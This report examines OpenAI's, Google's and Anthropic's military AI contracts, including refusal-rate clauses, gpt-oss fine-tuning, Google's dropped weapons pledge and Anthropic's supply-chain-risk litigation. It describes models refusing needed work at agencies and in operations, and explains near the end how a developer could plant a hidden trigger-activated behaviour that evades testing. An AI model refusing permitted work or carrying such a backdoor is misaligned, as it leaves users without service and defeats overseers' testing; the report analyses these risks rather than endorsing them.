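OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this contract, because such weapons would need a model on an "edge device". An edge device is hardware in or near the weapon, rather than in a distant data centre.

There is good evidence that weapons in combat often need their own computing power. Enemies jam radio links and bandwidth is scarce, so each drone in a military swarm must carry substantial processing power and act partly on its own, according to DroneDJ (2026). *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the defence company EdgeRunner AI, makes the same case for military AI generally, because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AI that runs on local devices, but the problem it describes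 is real.

These facts show that a weapon controlled from the cloud would be unreliable against a capable enemy, but not that it is impossible. The US military already flies large armed drones over satellite links, and a similar link could carry instructions from an AI model. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition does not depend on where the software runs, so if a model in a data centre chose a target and sent its coordinates to a missile with no person checking, the whole system would meet it.

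In February 2026, OpenAI was working with two defence companies that the Pentagon had picked to compete to build voice-controlled drone swarms. People familiar with the project said OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting, they said. DroneDJ reported that in one of the bids, led by Applied Intuition, OpenAI would supply only the "mission control" part.

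A human commander gives the orders in that design, so it does not cross OpenAI's red line. But it shows that a language model can pass instructions to drones without running on them. If another program gave the orders instead, the model could pass them on with no person involved.

Besides hosting, OpenAI cites its safety stack, the contract, existing law and its staff, and says it is "confident that this cannot happen". Together these make a better case than the claim about edge devices. For example, a filter run by OpenAI might well detect a steady stream of automated targeting requests. The protection this offers depends on whether OpenAI may block a use that the law allows.

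Many lethal uses would not involve an autonomous weapon. A cloud model could rank possible targets for an officer who then approves a strike, and none of the three red lines clearly forbids that. OpenAI's assurances therefore do not guarantee that its models will stay out of decisions about killing.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published an updated version of the 2025 prototype agreement, labelled P00003, that appeared to conflict with OpenAI's account of its safeguards. In a largely redacted passage, the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would decline as few requests as possible. The military has an ordinary reason to want this, since a bomb disposal team may need answers to questions about explosives. But fewer refusals could also weaken one of the controls that OpenAI says protect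 its red lines.

Several facts suggest that the clause was in the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the signed version included the clause.

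Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the actual contract. Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final agreement did not include it.

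Both accounts fit the signature of 6 February, which shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 but not that the released text was that version. The lawyer's first answer supports The Intercept's reading, though the lawyer could have wrongly assumed that the file was final. OpenAI's denial is specific and would be risky to invent, because the signed document could easily disprove it, but the company also has an obvious interest in denying the clause. No later evidence has settled the matter, but publishing the relevant page of the signed contract would.

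Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less. The clause would not necessarily contradict OpenAI's February statement that it was not providing "guardrails off" models, because a developer can train a model to answer more military questions and still filter the requests and answers.

### Military use of gpt-oss

The safeguards in the classified agreement do not apply to gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The company released two of them on 5 August 2025, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI explains in its help pages that the licence allows redistribution and commercial use. At least one US defence contractor has adapted gpt-oss for soldiers, and the Pentagon has cleared the models for sensitive unclassified work. There is less public evidence that particular units use them.

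OpenAI's two-sentence *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss expresses a hope that people will use the tools safely, responsibly and democratically, but it only requires them to obey the law. OpenAI states its red lines as limits on the use of "OpenAI technology", which would naturally include gpt-oss. Yet a contractor that lawfully used gpt-oss to direct an autonomous weapon would not break the gpt-oss policy. The models handle only text, so they could not interpret a drone's camera feed by themselves, but they could turn orders into commands for other software.

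FitzGerald and colleagues at the contractor, EdgeRunner, fine-tuned the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, and another used the summary and short extracts to write question-and-answer pairs. A third corrected small faults in the pairs and rejected poor ones. The finished model, EdgeRunner 20B, can run on a device with no network connection.

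FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four sets of military questions covering infantry and other combat roles, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general knowledge. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

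The company describes this as parity, but some of the tests were too small to establish that. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the 142 cyber questions, and the result still counted as a tie. The largest test, with 5,000 questions, is more persuasive, and EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors on it at medium effort. All four tests measured knowledge of military material, with another AI model marking the answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would help in an actual operation. They show that a small company can turn a free OpenAI model into a competent military reference tool without OpenAI's involvement. The fine-tuning also did little harm to the model's general abilities.

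EdgeRunner has since won a contract to develop specialised AI agents for the US Space Force, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force*. It has also built a model with the Army's AI centre, which cut errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. EdgeRunner's platform can run many different models, so these deals alone do not show that either service uses gpt-oss.

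The Pentagon can also use gpt-oss through Amazon. It became available on Amazon's government cloud in June 2026 for work up to Impact Level 5, the same level as GenAI.mil, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The approval also covers OpenAI's closed GPT models, so a military office can choose between open and closed models from the same supplier.

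## Google: the withdrawn pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Fourteen months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose".

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

The pledge grew out of staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage and helps the military find targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to end the company's part in it. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of employees resigned in May. Google then said it would not renew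 the contract, and a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not "design or deploy". One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technology likely to do more harm than good and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions.

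In the same post, Google said it would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. While the pledge was in force, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract, which The Next Web lists among the company's defence work since Maven.

The words "principal purpose" also narrowed the pledge. The main purpose of software that sorts drone footage is analysis, so Google could have argued that even Maven fell outside the ban. That argument is easier to make for a general-purpose model such as Gemini, which was not built to hurt people. But the word "implementation" might have extended the ban to particular deployments, such as building Gemini into a targeting system. So the 2018 text gave staff a good argument against some military uses of a general-purpose model, but not against classified work as a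 whole.

### The February 2025 revision

A later edition of Google's *AI Principles* ended its list of excluded applications with a warning that "this list may evolve". Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The table compares the 2018 text with the 2025 edition.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | None whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
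| **Surveillance** | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| **International law and human rights** | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Human oversight and checks "to align with" those principles |
| **Risk of harm** | Go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Much the same |

The 2018 list ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits. Under the 2025 text, Google can weigh a weapons project's benefits against its risks, as it would for any other project.

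Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that bodies such as the G7 had since published common standards. They also pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

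These are reasons to work with democratic governments, and perhaps to help arm them. They do not explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. The post does not mention that Google removed the list. When AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson only referred to the post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office called the new language vague in a letter to the company.

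Google still presents the principles as its guide. Its February 2026 progress report called them "north star standards", PC Gamer reported. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed", which could be true only of the period since February 2025.

### How a pledge differs from a usage policy

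Google's pledge restricted Google itself, whereas the usage policy that OpenAI changed in January 2024 binds customers. A company with only a usage policy can still build a targeting system for an army if its terms allow the army to use it, but Google could not have built one without breaking its pledge. The pledge gave Google no claim against a customer who misused an ordinary product. For that, Google relied on its terms of use, which it kept in 2025 and which prohibit, among other things, illegal use of its services.

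A company can rewrite a public pledge whenever it likes, and because Google's was not a contract, the employees who had relied on it had no obvious way to enforce it. For the six years and eight months it lasted, the pledge gave staff a published standard to hold projects against. Because it was public, outsiders could easily see when Google removed it.

A usage policy has more force against customers than a pledge does while it is in effect, because the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. But an important customer can negotiate its own terms, and the Pentagon has insisted on doing so. Once a limit is in a signed contract, neither side can normally remove it without the other's consent. How much protection the limit gives depends on whether its wording creates a duty.

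Google has turned down some weapons-related work since it withdrew the pledge. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI appears to have taken part in the same contest. A company can evidently refuse such work without a public pledge, but outsiders then have no published rule to help them predict what it will refuse next.

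### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described it as an amendment to an existing contract, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* dates to the previous November. Google already supplied Gemini for unclassified work through GenAI.mil.

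Neither side has published the text. Most of what the public knows comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. But a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, and Google's statement on surveillance and weapons closely resembles the reported clause.

Under Google's Pentagon deal, its models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this clause is not binding, because a contract would normally use "shall not" or "will not" to impose a duty, while "should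 not" means only that such use is unwelcome. If he is right, the Pentagon could ignore the clause without breaching the contract.

The clause would leave a lot open even if it were binding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, told The Information that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The oversight condition may also apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case the clause does not discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervises it.

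Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock reads the term as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. He told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks, but that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine OpenAI's assurances. On the public evidence, Google's terms are weaker, though that evidence is limited to a leak of Google's terms and the excerpts OpenAI chose to publish.

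The reported terms do not require Google to retrain Gemini, so the model may still refuse what it was trained to refuse, even if the Pentagon gets the filters loosened.

Under the agreement, Google has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making." It could presumably object to an unlawful use if it learned of one, but The Next Web reports that Google cannot see the requests, answers or resulting decisions on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. The known terms do not make clear whether Google could end the agreement early or withhold newer models, which might be its only real leverage.

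Google defended the deal as a responsible approach to national security, telling the Washington Examiner that it was providing access through a programming interface to its "commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). This kind of access can let Google keep control of the model weights, but it does not give Google a say over what the military does with the answers. The statement also suggests that soldiers and civilians will use much the same models, perhaps with different filters.

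A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously saw a danger in that, because Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons. He accepted that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried most that contracts like this one would set the terms for more capable systems, and that companies would find those terms hard to tighten later.

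### The employees' case and management's answer

Staff began organising before Google signed. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 900 Google employees publicly called on their company to support Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder. Over 100 separately urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any military deal that crossed those lines. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance that February.

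On 27 April, the day of the signing, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. By early May about 1,000 had signed, according to Nolan's anonymous researcher, the only source for that figure. Even 1,000 would be roughly a quarter of the number who had signed against Maven.

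Their demand went further than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had supplied classified networks and objected to only two uses. They argued that on classified work, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. The reported terms support this, as Google has no veto and the limits are probably unenforceable. Refusing all classified work would rule out harmless uses such as translation, and the Pentagon could turn to the other suppliers. But it would keep Google's models out of uses that Google cannot check.

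Transformer reported that management did not announce the deal to staff, who learned of it from news stories. In that Monday's internal newsletter, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, expressed support for a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI but did not mention a contract. According to one DeepMind researcher, senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands. A later memo told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

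Google publicly described its government work as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure, all of which the 2018 pledge would have allowed. The employees objected to other uses that the agreement also permits.

Staff had less bargaining power than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen people after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had also made refusal look riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing one contract, but by 2026 a supplier that refused could face government blacklisting.

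### Resignations and the union campaign

Some employees have since resigned in protest. A Google director left in June over the company's military contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). In July, Turner published his account of leaving. He had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, and writes that Google never evaluated it.

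Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. According to a Chinese-language account of a BBC report, Andreas Kirsch told the broadcaster that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed them. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts for compliance with its acceptable use policy and AI principles, though those principles stopped ruling out weapons in February 2025.

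DeepMind's British staff are now seeking a promise that would be harder for Google to withdraw. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

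The organisers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would let armed forces automate killing without limits. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and that 1,200 staff were involved. Google could not cancel such a right just by editing a web page. The right would protect individuals who object, but it would not stop Google from giving the work to someone else or change what the Pentagon may do with models it already has.

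## Anthropic: two restrictions and the supply-chain-risk dispute

Anthropic dropped most of its limits on military use of Claude but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in California has since found one designation unlawful, and a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the other. The lawsuits also produced an unusually detailed public account of how a military variant differs from the model everyone else uses.

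### How Claude reached the armed forces

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on weapons work, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, on a Palantir system cleared for secret material.

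The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It accessed the models through partners' platforms. By January 2026, the usage policy for those partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, well beyond the 2024 exceptions. The policy for Pentagon work had always included the two remaining bans.

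For most of this time the Pentagon did not treat those bans as a security problem. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Anthropic was therefore offering the same variant to the armed forces and to civilian officials, so an inspector could not tell from its name alone which kind of user it served.

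The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that they had also used Claude in the bombing of Iran described earlier. These reports do not establish how much either operation depended on the model. They also do not show a breach of Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, since people may have approved every strike.

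### Claude Gov and the public model

The California judge, Rita Lin, described three layers of protection on the public version of Claude. Claude Gov has weaker versions of some of them.

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Trained to follow human values and intentions | Separate models for national security users, which refuse less |
| **Monitoring** | Safeguards detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
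| **Usage policy** | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions, but bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

A government might want a separate variant because the public model can refuse prompts that its agencies need. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The CDC is a civilian body that needed fewer refusals for its specialist work, so a regulator could not assume that a model with looser safeguards was a military one.

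Lin found that the two bans were contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down.

The bans therefore depended heavily on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them. Anthropic would have learned of a breach only from a user, a contractor or a journalist. A contractual ban still has some force, since officials and contractors usually try not to break agreements.

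### The demand for all lawful uses

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two restrictions with Emil Michael at the Pentagon.

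Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was "not written to address", and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic had based the proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

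Amodei's argument about weapons would weaken if models became reliable enough, so it supports a temporary limit. But better models would make the surveillance problem worse, because they could extract more information from the same data.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide future uses. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Hegseth's January memorandum then made that principle standard for AI contracts.

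By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

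Hegseth threatened two penalties, one implying that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and the rest of the government. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

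Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. In the same post he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. OpenAI agreed its own terms for classified work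 the same day.

Michael then wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The determination rested on two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government purchasing more widely. According to Anthropic's (2026) appeals court petition, the notice under the 2018 law directed that the company's current and future products be excluded from government supply chains, including subcontracts.

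Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon's national security systems. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the 2018 law could also extend the exclusion to civilian agencies after a review by several departments.

Civilian agencies had already acted on Trump's order. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had concerns about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

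Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about its latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic control. Elected leaders answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes the result, whereas a software company answers to its owners. If every supplier could add its own rules on top of the law, commanders would have to keep track of different permissions for each tool.

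Limits can also be unclear when an officer needs a quick answer. For example, analysts who search intercepted foreign messages will find some from Americans, and it may be hard to say when that becomes mass surveillance. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December it would need to call the company "in real time" for an exception. No commander could rely on that in an emergency. Lin treated the remark as an offer to make exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage policy.

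Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during an active operation. An Anthropic executive had commented on that use to a company that supplies software to the military. Press reports have linked this to the Venezuela raid, but Lin's order does not name the operation or explain what worried the executive. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Still, the military depended on one supplier for frontier AI in classified work, so it had reason to worry about that supplier's future cooperation.

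Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the designation, made a similar point about dependence in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best reply is that it offered a product with stated limits, and the Pentagon could decline to buy it. The Pentagon had worked within those limits for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer also knows more than its customers about where a model fails, so a ban on a use it considers unsafe resembles a manufacturer's warning. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend this way because it also reflects a view about civil liberties.

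Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google and 149 former judges, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Thayer was the only outside party listed in support of the government.

These arguments about democratic control give the Pentagon good reason to choose a different supplier. To justify a supply-chain designation, the Pentagon also had to show that Claude, or Anthropic's influence over it, posed a risk that the two laws cover.

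### A fixed model and its successors

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence did not support this. When the Pentagon deploys a model, it receives a set of weights that do not change through use. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to install. Anthropic cannot send out a patch as ordinary software makers can.

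Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it cannot alter a model once the Pentagon is using it.

The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" update.

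The revised argument has a sounder technical basis. Anthropic decides what data goes into each new model and what the model learns to refuse. The Pentagon could keep an old model indefinitely, but to stay current it would have to keep accepting new ones from Anthropic.

Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally except in response to a rare word or situation. Testers would find the hidden behaviour only if one of their prompts triggered it. The behaviour is also very hard to find by inspecting the weights.

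But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Lin found no articulable reason to think that the company had tried or planned to sabotage its models. The Pentagon also controlled when it installed new versions of the models, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side before imposing a penalty.

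A model can also fail without sabotage, because even with fixed weights it can respond unexpectedly to a situation its testers did not try. At the May appeals court hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A refusal learned in training could stop a task at a bad moment, as the CDC found in a much less dangerous setting.

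The two contractual bans could not cause such a failure by themselves, because nothing in the deployed system enforced them. To link the bans to the danger Katsas described, the Pentagon must assume that Anthropic would build its views into later models. That is plausible, since the company openly trains Claude to follow certain values. But Anthropic could also tell the Pentagon what each model will refuse to do. Disclosed refusals would be a reason to reject a model, but they would not amount to sabotage.

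### Continued interest in Mythos

While the government defended the designations in court, it was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to defend computer systems. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

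Lin saw these talks, along with Michael's email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act, as evidence against the official reason for the designation. A government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to want the suspected saboteur's most capable model for sensitive work, or to use the Act to force an unwilling company to supply models that the company might poison.

A narrower fear could explain some of this. The Pentagon might use Mythos to find software flaws, where people can check its results, but refuse to rely on Claude in combat. However, the government gave Lin no evidence of why it wanted to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The Pentagon might instead have considered the usage restrictions themselves to be the risk, which forcing Anthropic to drop them would have removed. But the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract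 allowed, and by that argument a deal would not have removed the danger.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It had to bring them separately because Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other measures before Lin in San Francisco.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

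| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| **Legal definition of the risk** | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Must the supplier mean harm?** | Yes | No |
| **Was it retaliation for speech?** | Yes | No |
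| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found serious faults in how the Pentagon made the decision. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the records contained only a bare statement that none were available. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it.

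In Lin's view, the measures also violated the Constitution because the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She cited Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without complaint.

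That reply is less persuasive than the memorandum, because Hegseth had changed the Pentagon's policy in January. The restrictions might have become unacceptable then, regardless of what Anthropic said in public. A policy of buying only unrestricted models would justify ending the contracts, but it would not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated business. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin struck down that order and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban, but confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

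In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. They ruled that "manipulate" in the 2018 law can mean to operate or control something skilfully, and that "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. They read neither word as requiring a bad motive or a secret act. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", in a passage quoted by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

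According to Reuters, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

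Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law much as Lin had read section 3252, as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. Courts often interpret a general term in a list by the words around it, and "manipulate" appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously", which supports her reading. She also warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

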